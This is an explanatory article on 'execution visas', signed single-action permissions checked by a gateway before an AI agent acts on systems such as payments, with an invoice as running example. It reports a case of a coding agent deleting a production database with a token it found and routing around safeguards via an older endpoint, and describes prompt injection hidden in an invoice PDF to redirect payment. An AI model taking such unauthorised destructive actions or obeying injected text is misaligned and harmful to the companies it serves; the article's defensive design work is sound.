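# Access control and execution visas for autonomous software agents acting on enterprise systems

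## What is an execution visa, and why is an agent's login not enough?

An execution visa is a short-lived, verifiable permission that lets a software agent carry out one authorised action, or a tightly bounded set of actions, on a company's systems. A component separate from the agent issues the permission after a person or a policy has authorised the action, and a checkpoint in front of the company's systems lets the action through only if it matches the permission. The term is not standard, and papers on the subject use "grant", "pass", "permit", "capability token" and "execution identity" for much the same thing.

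An *agent* here is software, usually built on a language model, that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. Early language models only produced text, but agents also call tools that read files, send messages, change records or move money. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 such tools that developers created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026 for a single connection standard, the Model Context Protocol, with a growing share built to take actions. A company that connects an agent to its payment system has to decide what the agent may do there, and most existing access systems are too coarse for that decision.

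### One invoice

Suppose a company receives invoice INV-4471, for €18,400, from a supplier. The company's accounts-payable agent reads the invoice inbox, compares each invoice with the purchase order and proposes payments. For INV-4471, it proposes to pay €18,400 into the bank account the company has on file for the supplier.

The payment system is the *target system*, the enterprise system whose records or state the action changes. The *principal* is the person, organisation or program on whose authority the agent acts. Here that is the company, or in practice whoever in the finance department is responsible for supplier payments. Surapani and colleagues call every layer from the human user down to the tool a principal, but they too treat the human at the top as the source of legitimate authority, to whom every later action should trace back.

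*Authentication* establishes who is making a request. *Authorisation* is the decision that a given principal or agent may take a given action under stated conditions. A finance manager's explicit yes to an invoice is an *approval*. It can inform the authorisation decision but does not settle it, because company rules may still forbid payment until the goods arrive. The *decision point* evaluates those rules and returns allow, deny or ask, where "ask" sends the matter to a person. The *gateway*, which sits between the agent and the payment system, enforces the result and is the only component that can pass the payment on.

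### What the key leaves open

The agent usually authenticates to the payment system with an API key or access token, a long secret string sent with each request. The payment system uses this string to attribute the request to the accounts-payable agent and look up what that agent's account may do, such as create payments. The string contains no information about INV-4471, the €18,400 or the supplier's bank account, so it would be just as valid with a request to pay €184,000 to a stranger.

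Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Toward cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, put the gap in logical form. Write Aᵢ for an agent and qᵢ for one concrete request that it makes. Then

AuthN(Aᵢ) ⇏ AuthZ(qᵢ)

where the struck arrow means "does not imply": authentication may be necessary for authorisation, but it is never sufficient. They add a second line for the case in which a user U has delegated a capability κ, meaning authority over some class of operations, to the agent:

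Delegate(U, Aᵢ, κ) ⇏ AuthZ(qᵢ)

A finance manager who tells the agent to "handle supplier invoices" has delegated a task but has not settled whether the agent may pay INV-4471. Whether the company permits that payment can depend on the destination account, the state of the order, the version of the policy in force and the time of the request. The distinction is old, but the notation makes clear that a login and a general instruction are not enough to prove authority, though people commonly accept them as proof.

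A key of this sort is a *standing permission*: access that stays open until someone removes it, whatever the task. Companies have used standing permissions for decades, and they are tolerable for ordinary software. A programmer writes the monthly payment run in advance, a colleague reviews it, and it does the same thing every month. The key may allow much more, but the program does only what it was written to do. An agent lacks that restraint because it composes its actions at run time from whatever it has read. Surapani and colleagues make the same comparison, noting that planning steps, retrieved documents and arguments written by a model now lie between the person's request and the action that reaches the target system.

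Keys also leak, and a leaked key works for whoever holds it. In October 2026 an intruder broke into Railway, a cloud hosting company. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026) write in *Incident Report* that the intruder chained several exploits and decrypted stored variables from at most 1.85% of customer workspaces, about 100,000 of them. Developers commonly keep keys in such variables. The intruder could have used any payment key among them until somebody replaced it.

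A company can restrict the key to making payments of no more than €20,000 to registered suppliers. These limits are easy to set and prevent a lot of misuse, but they would not stop the agent from paying INV-4471 twice, or paying it while the company disputes the delivery, because both payments go to the right account for an acceptable sum. Preventing them requires a component that checks each payment when the agent attempts it. Once a company has built that component, it needs the key only to identify the caller.

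### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to run reservations and payments. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the company lost its production database on 24 April 2026. According to its founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, published the next day, a coding agent (Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) was doing routine work in the staging environment, a test copy of the live system. It hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the database. To do this, it used a token it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token also allowed the agent to delete the production volume, which it did with a single API call that took nine seconds.

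Railway does not dispute how the deletion happened. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes, "The request was authenticated, and our API honored it." The API would have done the same for a command typed by an engineer or sent by a build script. Authentication worked as designed, but nobody had authorised the deletion, and no component that handled the request checked whether anybody had.

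Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a weaker token. Crane says that Railway offered no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists account-wide, workspace and project tokens, and says that a customer can restrict a project token to one environment. He also describes a separate sign-in route for third-party applications, with finer permissions, but concedes that the token-creation page did not make the choice obvious. Crane therefore seems to be wrong about environments, but he may be right about operations, since none of the three token types, as Abdelwahab describes them, limits its holder to managing domains.

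The damage was smaller than it first looked. In *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, Farrant (2026) reports that the outage lasted more than 30 hours and that Crane confirmed on the Monday that PocketOS had its data back. In *Changelog #0288* (2026), Railway blames a "long-lived account-scoped token" on a developer's machine. It also announces that volume deletions through the API now take 48 hours to become final, as deletions through the dashboard already did.

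The customer and the host agree about the request, the token's excessive access and the missing delay, even though they were arguing in public and had reason to disagree. Futurism rightly warns that the account of the agent's reasons is unreliable, because it comes largely from an apology the agent wrote when Crane asked it to explain itself. A language model will produce a plausible explanation on request, whether or not that explanation describes what led to the action.

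If Railway had required a visa for every volume deletion, the gateway would have stopped the agent despite its valid token. A token restricted to staging might also have stopped it, and is a much simpler remedy. According to Abdelwahab, the agent bypassed Railway's newer safeguards by calling an older API endpoint directly, so a visa would have helped only if that endpoint required one too. The incident is strong evidence that a valid credential does not show that anyone authorised the action, but it is weaker evidence for visas in particular.

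### Hidden instructions and the confused deputy

No attacker took part at PocketOS, but an accounts-payable agent reads mail from strangers all day, so its designers have to expect one. In *prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads in order to change what the agent does. The PDF of INV-4471 might contain a line, in white type on a white page, stating that the supplier has changed banks and that payment should go to a new account. A language model receives its user's instructions and the document's contents as one run of text, with no reliable marker of which words it should obey. The agent may then propose to pay €18,400 to the attacker, and authentication will succeed because the agent is using the company's genuine key.

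Surapani and colleagues classify this as a way to bypass authorisation, whereas others have treated it only as a weakness of the model. They point out that an inbox is both a resource the agent needs permission to read and a source of untrusted text. A sound decision about a payment therefore requires a record of who passed authority to whom and a record of where the content behind the proposal came from. A key contains at most the start of the authority record, and nothing about the content's origin.

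The underlying fault is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an episode at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Tymshare had given its compiler (a program that translates source code) the right to write files in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The compiler also let each user name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to overwrite that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's rights, so the compiler overwrote it and the billing information was lost.

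This compiler is a *confused deputy*, a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. The compiler drew its authority from both the user who ran it and the licence from Tymshare, and Hardy traced the problem to its inability to keep the two apart. The code that wrote the debugging file was correct until Tymshare granted the licence. The accounts-payable agent is in the same position because it holds the company's authority to pay but takes the payee's details from a document that an outsider wrote.

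The person who misleads the deputy can also be a colleague with a perfectly good login. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the condition as a pair of statements about R, the set of permitted pairings of a party with a resource:

(user, target) ∉ R, while (agent, target) ∈ R

Its example is an employee who asks an agent to list everyone's salaries. The agent is allowed to open the personnel database but the employee isn't, so if the agent complies, it lets the employee use its access. In the invoice case, a warehouse clerk who isn't allowed to make payments might ask the agent to speed up payment of INV-4471. The agent has to act on the clerk's permissions, but a key issued to the agent records only the agent's own.

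Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. A user with no right to the billing file has no such reference to hand over, so the trick fails. An execution visa likewise both identifies a payment and authorises it. But this does not by itself stop prompt injection. If the issuer signs whatever the agent proposes, the attacker's account number can end up in a valid visa. The issuer must base its decision on facts that the agent cannot change, such as the company's own register of supplier accounts.

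Common toolkits for building agents leave that decision to whoever assembles the system. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) distinguishes between which tools are available to an agent and whether a particular call, with its specific values, may go ahead. He read the public source code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's agent toolkit. All three restrict which tools are available, but by default none checks the values in each call against a policy and refuses the call if the check fails. He then fed LangChain a fixed, malicious model output that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, and the default code carried it out. When the same call had to pass a separate decision point holding a list of verified accounts, the decision point refused it and the tool never ran.

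The merchant's system was a mock-up, the author was testing his own remedy, and a developer can add such a check to any of the three toolkits. Within those limits, the finding about defaults is easy to verify because the code is public. It is harder to establish how often models emit such calls. Mellafe Zuvic cites a companion test of 27 models in which the injected text presented the forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. Twelve cheaper models attempted the action in 60.3% of trials on average, and fifteen flagship models in 18.9%. These attempts took place in a sandbox, the comparison has no confidence interval, and individual models ranged from no attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to an attempt in every trial by GPT-4o mini. A company can evidently lower the risk by choosing a better model, but it should not rely on that choice alone, since the agent at PocketOS ran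 on a flagship model and went wrong without an attacker.

### Where the word comes from

In 1987, Deborah Estrin and Gene Tsudik proposed a "visa scheme" for computer networks, named after the stamp in a passport. Organisations had begun to connect their networks and wanted to control which packets of data, or datagrams, crossed their borders. Estrin, Mogul and colleagues set out the developed version in *Visa Protocols for Controlling Inter-Organizational Datagram Flow* (1988). They credit David Reed with first suggesting the idea, which J. Mracek then documented. To reach another organisation, a computer first applies to an access control server on each side. If both servers approve the request, they supply what the computer needs to stamp its datagrams, and the border gateways pass stamped datagrams until the visa expires or a server revokes it.

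In this scheme the server makes the decision and the gateway only checks it. Estrin and colleagues divided the work this way largely for speed, so that the slow reasoning happened once per connection and the gateway ran only a quick test on each datagram. Execution visas keep this division as much for safety as for speed.

The meaning of "visa" changed even within this small literature. In 1987 it meant the cryptographic key that produced the stamp. By 1988 it meant the stamp itself, a usage the researchers thought closer to ordinary English. In 1992 Tsudik, in *Policy Enforcement in Stub Autonomous Domains*, used it for a sealed certificate from the access control server that contained an expiry time and conditions, and called the mark on each packet a "visa-stamp". An execution visa most resembles Tsudik's certificate.

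Two features of the network protocols do not carry over to agents. First, their servers authorised two computers to communicate, but the gateways could not interpret the data that passed between them. A check on a payment has to read the amount and the account. Second, Estrin and colleagues assumed that an organisation could trust certain computers not to misuse their visas. Tsudik admitted that a participating machine might still act as a conduit for parties without their own authorisation. An agent under prompt injection can act as a conduit in the same way.

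Later uses of the word have little to do with networks. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, which sets standards for sharing genetic data, gives a researcher a digital "passport" containing signed "visas", each recording something such as a data committee's grant of access to a dataset. Such a visa gives a person access to a body of data rather than authorizing a specific action. AgentVisa, a small software project of 2025, applied the metaphor to AI agents. Its developer, a solo programmer in Melbourne who signs himself Chris, proposed that companies replace an agent's permanent "passport", a static API key, with a temporary "work visa" for each task. His service links a short-lived credential to a user and a set of permissions. He acknowledged that it is most useful when the receiving system can also verify the credential. The term has no connection with the payments company Visa.

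The comparison with travel holds in several respects. A passport establishes identity and a visa grants permission, different officials issue and inspect the visa, and visas expire. However, a travel visa leaves most of a person's conduct after entry open, whereas an execution visa for INV-4471 should permit only one payment. A traveller can stand at only one border post at a time, but a program can present the same visa a thousand times in a second, so enforcing single use needs a separate mechanism. A consulate can also ask applicants why they want to travel and judge the answer, while an agent's stated purpose is more text from the same model, and an attacker may have influenced it.

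### From proposal to receipt

To pay invoice INV-4471, the agent proposes a payment of €18,400 to the supplier's registered account. The decision point checks the proposal against company policy and the supplier register, and sends it to the finance manager if policy requires a person's approval. If the payment is allowed, an *issuer*, which the company keeps separate from both the agent and the payment system, signs a visa that covers only this payment and expires soon afterwards. The agent submits the payment and the visa to the gateway, which checks that the signature is genuine, that the payment matches the one the issuer signed for, and that the visa has not expired or been used. If injected text has changed the account number since the decision, the payment no longer matches and the gateway rejects it. Otherwise the gateway passes the payment to the payment system, which carries it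 out and reports back. The gateway then stores a *receipt*, a signed record linking the payment, its visa and the reported outcome. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández distinguish between evidence of identity, authorisation and execution. Here the login identifies who asked, the visa records what the company allowed, and the receipt records what the payment system reported doing.

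## What must a visa contain to cover one action and no other?

The gateway can detect a changed payment only if the visa specifies the detail that changed. A signed visa stating only that the accounts-payable agent may make payments would restrict the agent no more than its API key does. A visa needs eleven fields to cover only INV-4471.

| Field | Value for INV-4471 | Misuse if the issuer leaves it out |
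|---|---|---|
| Agent | The accounts-payable agent | Another agent that gets hold of a copy can use it |
| Principal | The head of supplier payments | A clerk with no right to pay can borrow the agent's right, and nobody can tell from the visa |
| Authorisation reference | Decision record 20817 | The issuer can sign visas for decisions that nobody made, and auditors have nothing to compare them with |
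| Action | Create a payment | The agent can use the same details to set up a monthly standing order |
| Parameters | INV-4471, €18,400.00, the supplier's account number | The agent can change the sum, the account or the invoice |
| Target | The live payment system | The agent can make the payment from a subsidiary's system instead |
| Intended gateway | The payments gateway | A second gateway, unaware that the first has accepted the visa, can accept it again |
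| Policy version | Version 12 | A visa issued under old rules still works after the company tightens them |
| Expiry | Five minutes after issue | A visa left in a log file works months later |
| One-use number | A random number that never recurs | The agent can pay the same invoice repeatedly until the visa expires |
| Signature | The issuer's | Anyone can write a visa |

The parameters must include the supplier's account number as well as its name. If the visa contained only the name, someone could edit the supplier register after the approval and redirect the money without changing the visa. The parameters must also include the invoice number, because the same supplier may have sent another invoice for €18,400 that the company disputes.

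Shi and Mou (2026), in *When Approval Becomes Execution*, found that a document service in a simulated office accepted approval tokens without checking that the approval covered the request. They recommend, but did not test, binding each token to the requester's identity, the approver's authority, the resource, the action, the destination or recipient, the purpose and an expiry time. Purpose is the hardest of these to use because the issuer cannot rely on the agent's own account of it. An invoice number is a better statement of purpose because the issuer can look it up in the company's records.

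### Amount and payee in payment law and OAuth

European payment law already ties a customer's consent to an amount and a payee. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets technical rules for "strong customer authentication", the extra check a bank makes when a customer pays online. Article 5 requires the bank to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both, and the code the bank accepts must match the amount and payee the payer originally agreed to. This is called *dynamic linking*. If malicious software on the payer's computer swaps the account number after the payer has confirmed, the code no longer matches the payment.

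The regulation does not prescribe a technique for generating the authentication code. Its preamble, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018), mentions one-time passwords, digital signatures and other cryptographic methods. The European banking supervisor, the EBA, adds that a bank need not compute the code on the payer's device. Such a code establishes who is paying and, like a visa, ties that person's consent to particular facts.

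Batches of payments are harder to cover precisely. For these, the EBA cites Article 5(3)(b), which requires the authentication to be specific to the total amount and to the payees. Under that wording, a code for a batch of €18,400 to one supplier and €600 to another would still be valid if somebody swapped the two amounts, since neither the total nor the payees would change. A bank can prevent this by linking the code to every line of the batch, and an agent's visa should do at least the same.

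The other precedent comes from OAuth, the protocol through which people let one program use another service on their behalf. OAuth tokens traditionally contain *scopes*, short labels such as "read profile", which work for broad permissions but cannot express a payment of a given sum. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, RFC 9396) added a structured field called `authorization_details`. Its main example is a payment of €123.50 to "Merchant A", with the currency, the payee's account number and the address of the payment service. The sample token also contains the issuer, the intended recipient, an expiry time and a transaction number. It includes the account the money will leave, which the user chose while authorising the payment. For INV-4471, an issuer can fill in the company's paying account from its own records, so that the agent cannot choose it.

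That token already has most of the fields in a visa. However, the standard does not require a policy version or limit a token to one use, and the token in the sample response lasts an hour. The standard also lets each service define its own types of permission. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), still a draft, proposes a way for programs to discover which details a service expects, and a standard error message for requests that omit some. Until services adopt something like it, the developer of the accounts-payable agent has to agree on the fields with the payment service beforehand.

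### Turning the payment into a digest

The visa must contain the payment's details in a form that the gateway can compare with the agent's request. JSON, the text format that most web services use, lets programs write the same data with the fields in any order, with extra spaces, or with 4.50 in place of 4.5. Each version has a different *cryptographic hash*, a short, fixed-length value computed from the text, because changing even one character produces an unrelated value.

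Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* (RFC 8785), define one fixed form. A program that follows the scheme removes the spaces between elements, sorts the field names, writes numbers by a single set of rules and encodes the result in UTF-8, the usual encoding for text on the web. With a sample account number, the payment becomes a single line:

`{"account":"DE02100100109307118603","amount":"18400.00","currency":"EUR","invoice":"INV-4471","operation":"create_payment","target":"payments-live"}`

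The binding then takes five steps:

1. The issuer writes the authorised payment in the fixed form.
2. It hashes that line. The result is the *action digest*.
3. It adds the digest to the other fields of the visa and signs the whole.
4. When the agent submits the payment, the gateway writes the submitted payment in the same fixed form and hashes it.
5. The gateway verifies the signature and compares its own digest with the one in the visa.

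If injected text has caused the agent to submit €18,900, the gateway hashes a line containing `"18900.00"` instead of `"18400.00"`. That one-character difference changes the digest, so the gateway refuses the payment. The agent cannot edit the visa to match, because any edit invalidates the signature. Its only other option would be to find a different payment with the same digest, and nobody knows a practical way to do that with a modern hash function such as SHA-256.

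The gateway must compute the digest in step 4 from the payment it is about to send. If it copies a digest supplied by the agent, the comparison can succeed whatever the payment contains. The gateway must also send exactly what it hashed, because the check can't detect changes made afterward.

The gateway must decide whether a request written by one program describes the payment that another program authorised, so both programs need to use the same fixed form. Protecting the visa from tampering would not require that form, because the issuer could sign the exact bytes of its own record. Rundgren and colleagues note that JSON Web Signature, a widely used signing standard, works in roughly this way.

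### Two spellings of one payment

A fixed form for JSON does not standardize the values inside each field. One program may write the amount as `"18400"` and another as `"18400.00"`, or one may include spaces in the account number and another omit them. These different strings produce different digests, so the gateway refuses a legitimate payment.

Rundgren and colleagues show how software can change the digest of data without changing its meaning. In their example, a program reads the string `"055"`, converts it into a number and writes it back as `"55"`. It also rewrites a time ending in `10Z` as `10.000Z`. They tell programmers to keep such values as plain strings and convert them separately when a calculation needs them. Names have a similar problem, since a computer can store "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent, and the scheme deliberately does not convert one form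 to the other. The order of a list also affects the digest, so a batch listing INV-4471 before INV-4472 has a different digest from the same batch in reverse.

These mismatches are safe because no money moves, but suppliers get paid late and engineers come under pressure to loosen the comparison. A better remedy is for the company to set the format of every field in advance, with two decimal places for amounts and no spaces in account numbers, and to reject anything else before hashing.

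The reverse error, in which two different payments share one digest, is much more dangerous. The simplest cause is leaving a relevant fact out of the fixed form. If the line above had no currency, a payment of 18,400 Swiss francs would match a visa for €18,400.

Two long reference numbers could also become identical, because JavaScript's number rules, which the scheme adopts, write both 9223372036854775807 and 9223372036854775806 as 9223372036854776000. Rundgren and colleagues therefore require programs to write such numbers as strings, and they advise against ordinary JSON numbers for money. They also ban repeated field names, because a request could otherwise contain two amounts, and the gateway might check one while the payment system paid the other.

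RFC 8785 is an informational document, not an official internet standard, so a company cannot assume that its suppliers' software follows it. This hardly matters within one company if the issuer and the gateway use the same code.

### What the digest, the visa hash and the signature each prove

Wang (2026), in *ZeroGate*, describes a working version of this design and tests it. He works for Ond Holdings, which develops OSuite, a system for governing agents, and he calls the visa an "ActionPass". His design uses two hashes and a signature. Write *a* for the action, *C(a)* for its agreed representation, *S* for the function that turns a record into fixed text, and *P* for the visa's contents apart from its own hash. Then

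h = SHA256(S(C(a)))

H = SHA256(S(P))

σ = Sign(issuer's key, label + H)

The action digest *h*, which Wang calls a fingerprint, identifies the payment. Anyone who knows the details of INV-4471 can calculate it, so having the digest doesn't prove permission. The visa hash *H* covers the digest and everything else in the visa, including the holder, the policy reference, the expiry time and the one-use number. If an attacker extends the expiry by a year, *h* stays the same but *H* changes. The attacker can calculate a new *H* for the altered visa but cannot produce the signature σ, which requires the issuer's private key. The label in the signed text marks the message as a visa, so nobody can reuse a signature the issuer made for another purpose.

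The signature proves that the issuer made this statement about this payment. Wang adds that it does not prove the issuer decided correctly. If the supplier register already contains an attacker's account, the issuer can sign a valid visa for paying the attacker. The signature also does not show that the agent presenting the visa is the one it names.

Wang's code sorts field names but does not claim to follow RFC 8785, so a gateway built by another company could calculate a different digest for the same payment. His representation of an action also includes the software environment it runs in, so two agents uploading the same file, one through a browser and the other through an API, may need separate visas. Needing separate visas is inconvenient, but the stricter check errs on the side of refusing an action.

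### Wang's tests and timings

To test the rules, Wang wrote 73 scenarios, such as a changed recipient, an exhausted budget or a visa presented in the wrong session. He turned each one into a payment, an email, a software deployment and a storage request, and ran each version five times. This gave 100 requests that the gate should allow and 1,360 that it should block. The full set of checks handled every request correctly.

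When Wang removed the check that ties the visa to the action, 140 of the 1,360 forbidden requests got through. A version that compared only the action let through 1,200. One that checked only whether the operation and the resource were on a permitted list, which is roughly what an API key with scopes provides, let through 1,300. A visa therefore needs the other fields as well as the action digest.

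The exact proportions mean little, because they depend on which scenarios Wang wrote. He also wrote the expected answers and the code under test, so the perfect score shows that the program follows his specification, but not that the specification covers what attackers will try.

In a separate set of fault tests, the gate rejected a changed payload, an expired visa and a bad signature. When eight processes tried to use the same visa at the same time, only one succeeded.

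Wang also timed 4,800 writes to Microsoft's Azure cloud storage, all of which succeeded. In half of them, the program requested a visa only when it was ready to act. In the other half, it obtained visas for a whole batch before working through it.

| Requests in progress | Last step, visa requested on the spot | Last step, visa prepared earlier | Whole job, on the spot | Whole job, prepared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
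| 1 | 25.0 ms | 11.4 ms | 53 ms | 4,257 ms |
| 8 | 45.4 ms | 10.3 ms | 131 ms | 1,577 ms |
| 32 | 334.0 ms | 9.8 ms | 484 ms | 2,013 ms |

The figures for the last step are 95th percentiles (95% of requests took no longer), while those for the whole job are averages. When the visa had already been issued, the check took about 10 milliseconds, including rebuilding the action, verifying the signature and recording the use in a database. Requesting the visa at the time of the action added little time when the system was quiet but a lot when it was busy.

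Preparing visas early made the whole job take longer at every load, because each action had to wait for the rest of its batch. Wang acknowledges this and claims only a shorter last step. His issuer was a simple automatic policy running in the same data-centre zone as the client, so the timings leave out delays from long network distances and human approval. Neither the 10 milliseconds nor the 334 would matter for INV-4471, which may wait hours for the finance manager, but they would matter to an agent that makes thousands of small changes a day.

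### Binding the visa to the agent's key

Wang's visas name the agent, the principal and the session. The gate compares these names with what the surrounding software reports, but Wang acknowledges that a match does not prove who is presenting the visa. A thief who copies the visa and can reach the gateway directly could claim the same names.

Most OAuth tokens share this weakness with API keys, which is why WorkOS's *DPoP (RFC 9449) explained* (2026) calls them bearer tokens. Fett, Campbell and colleagues standardised a remedy in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*. The program that will use a token first creates a key pair and keeps the private key to itself. The server that issues the token records a fingerprint of the public key inside it. With every request, the program signs a short proof containing the web address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token.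 The receiving server checks the proof against the fingerprint in the token. A thief who has copied the token but not the private key cannot produce a valid proof, and the unique number helps the server spot a repeated one.

A visa can use the same method by storing the fingerprint of the agent's public key in its agent field. The visa still needs the action digest, because the proof covers the request's address and method but not its contents. An agent could present a genuine proof with a payment of €18,900, and only the digest would expose the change.

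Holder binding doesn't protect against prompt injection either, since a hijacked agent still has its own key. The company should at least keep that key in the software around the language model, where the model cannot access it and reveal it to an attacker. The benefit of holder binding also depends on how much the visa allows. A thief with the visa for INV-4471 could only pay the right supplier the right amount, perhaps at a bad time. A stolen visa for any payment under €20,000 would be much more valuable, so holder binding is worth the extra work for a visa that broad.

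### Exact, bounded and task-wide visas

Suppose the company expects 40 invoices this week, including INV-4471. An exact visa covers one payment with every detail fixed. A bounded visa sets limits and lets the agent choose within them. A task-wide visa covers whatever the agent needs to do to finish a job.

| Width | What the visa covers | Worst a hijacked agent can do | Visas needed | If the plan is unknown at the start |
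|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | €18,400 to one account for INV-4471 | Make the approved payment at a bad moment | 40 | The agent must request each visa once it knows the details |
| Bounded | Up to €20,000 per payment to registered suppliers, €150,000 in total | Spend €150,000 on wrong or duplicate payments to real suppliers | 1 | Works while the agent stays within the limits |
| Task-wide | "Clear this week's supplier invoices" | Anything the gateway cannot rule out as part of the task | 1 | Works for almost any plan |

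The exact visa is the easiest to check, because the gateway only has to test whether two digests are equal. Wang illustrates how strict this is with a refund. An agent asks for permission to refund up to 100 units, and company policy allows up to 60. The issuer then signs a visa for a refund of exactly 40. If the agent decides to refund 30 instead, it needs a new visa, even though 30 is less than 40 and well within the policy. He writes the relationship as

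E ⊆ G ⊆ R

where *R* is the set of actions the agent asked for, *G* the set the company granted, and *E* the set the agent can still carry out at a given moment. With an exact visa, *E* contains one action at most, and none after the agent has used it.

With a bounded visa, the gateway checks whether a payment falls within the visa's limits, rather than whether it exactly matches one approved payment. This may require the gateway to consult the supplier register and keep a running total. Without the total, a limit of €20,000 per payment would not stop an agent from making a thousand payments. Wang's gate does not support bounded visas, which he says would need an explicit rule for which actions they cover, a policy on delegation and shared accounting.

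Lodderstedt and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with OAuth. They found no general way to tell whether one structured permission is narrower than another, because each service gives its fields their own meaning. Permission to write may include permission to read in one service but not in another. Their format also combines every item in one list with every item in the others. A request for "read" and "write" on "contacts" and "photos" therefore covers all four combinations, even if the program only needs to read the contacts and write the photos. A bounded visa that listed two suppliers and two amounts in this style would let the agent pay either amount to either supplier.

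Task-wide visas are attractive because an agent often works out its plan as it goes. It may find that an invoice lacks an order number, search the inbox and write to the supplier before it can propose a payment. But the gateway receives separate requests and cannot reliably identify which of them belong to the task. Wang warns that approving a whole series as one task can hide an extra action inside it. In his example, approval to deploy software does not extend to notifying a new outside recipient. Broad approval can be risky even for reads, because a read can disclose data.

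When the plan is unknown, the issuer can still grant exact visas, but it cannot sign them in advance. The agent can search, compare and draft first, then request a visa when it knows the account and the amount. Every payment then requires a request to the issuer, which took milliseconds in Wang's tests when software made the decision. If a person has to decide each time, 40 requests are a burden.

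One way to lighten that burden without widening the visa is to submit the payments as a batch. If the payment system accepts the whole batch as one request, a single exact visa can cover all 40 payments, provided the digest covers every line. The finance manager then reviews one list. Wang allows this for operations that the target system carries out as a unit, but not for separate calls bundled for convenience.

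The alternative is to put the limits in the company's policy and keep the visas exact. The finance manager approves the limits once, the decision point applies them to each invoice, and the issuer signs a separate visa for each payment that passes. For routine invoices this seems the best of the arrangements, since people make few decisions and the gateway still performs the simplest possible check. But it depends heavily on the policy. If no rule checks for duplicate invoices, the issuer will sign a second exact visa for INV-4471.

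## Who grants the visa, and how is that body kept apart from the system that acts?

Most companies already stop one employee from both entering and releasing a payment, a rule known as *maker-checker*. The maker enters INV-4471 in the accounting system, and the checker compares it with the purchase order and releases it. A spending-authority table sets out who can be the checker. In the example company, a team leader can release up to €5,000, the finance manager up to €25,000, and the chief financial officer larger sums. INV-4471 is for €18,400, so the finance manager must be the checker.

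Maker-checker is a form of *separation of duties*, the rule that no single party may both authorise and carry out a sensitive action. Accounting systems apply the rule when an administrator assigns permissions and again at each transaction. An employee who can edit the supplier register should not also be able to release payments, because she could enter her own bank account under a supplier's name and pay herself. A finance manager who can release payments still can't release one he entered.

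When a company connects an agent, letting its account both enter and release payments saves some setup work but removes the protection of a separate check, because the agent can approve its own payments. Having a second agent check them helps only if the same mistake or attacker is unlikely to mislead both agents.

### Certified programs and permissions that run out

David Clark and David Wilson turned these accounting habits into a security model in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). Military systems mainly guarded secrets, whereas businesses worried more about fraud and error. In Clark and Wilson's model, nobody changes important data directly. A clerk can't edit the ledger but can run a certified program that posts the debit and the credit together. The system stores permissions as triples,

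(user, program, data)

so the finance manager may, for example, run the release program on invoices awaiting payment. Somebody must also check that the triples, taken together, keep duties apart. Clark and Wilson's own example is a purchase, in which employees authorise the order, record the delivery, record the invoice and authorise the payment. If one employee can do all of this, he can pay a fictitious company for goods that never arrive. If different employees do it, they have to conspire.

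Two other rules in the model matter for agents. The first requires any program that takes in outside data to turn it into a valid record or reject it, whatever the data contain. A supplier's PDF is outside data, and nobody can certify what a language model will do with every possible text, so the agent's output should count only as a proposal. The second rule bars anyone who certifies a program, or changes the list of people who may run it, from running it themselves.

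A triple has no time limit. Roshan Thomas and Ravi Sandhu addressed this in *Task-Based Authorization Controls* (1997), where the system activates a permission when a workflow reaches the step that needs it, counts each use, and then withdraws it. Older models treated the set of permissions *P* as a selection from combinations of subjects *S*, objects *O* and actions *A*. Thomas and Sandhu added usage and validity counts *U* and authorisation steps *AS*:

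P ⊆ S × O × A × U × AS

An authorisation step has been compared to a signature on a paper form. In the invoice case, no permission to pay exists while the agent reads the inbox. The permission begins when the company authorises the payment and ends once that payment is made. An execution visa is a portable version of this permission that a gateway can check without being part of the workflow system that granted it.

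### Six roles for one invoice

To pay INV-4471 with a visa, the company divides the work of maker and checker among six parties.

| Role | What it needs to know | What it holds | What an intruder who controls it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | The invoice, the order and the fate of its proposals | Its own login key | Propose false payments, or submit an approved one at a bad moment |
| Decision point | The policy, the supplier register, past payments and any approval | A key for signing decisions | Obtain a visa for any payment |
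| Finance manager | The payment's details and the evidence for it | A passkey on a phone | Approve payments of up to €25,000 that the policy otherwise permits |
| Issuer | The decision record and the payment's details | The visa signing key | Sign visas for payments that nobody authorised |
| Gateway | The visa, the submitted payment and the list of used visas | The issuer's public key and the payment system's credential | Make payments without a visa |
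| Payment system | The payment and the paying account | The connection to the bank | Pay anyone |

The agent never holds the payment system's credential, so an intruder who takes over the agent can only ask for payments. The gateway is a much better target, but an intruder there can't forge a visa because the gateway has only the public half of the issuer's key. If the company compares its bank statement with its visas every day, on a machine that the gateway can't alter, it will find any payment made without a visa. An intruder with the issuer's signing key could forge visas that pass this comparison, so the company would have to compare the visas with the decision records instead.

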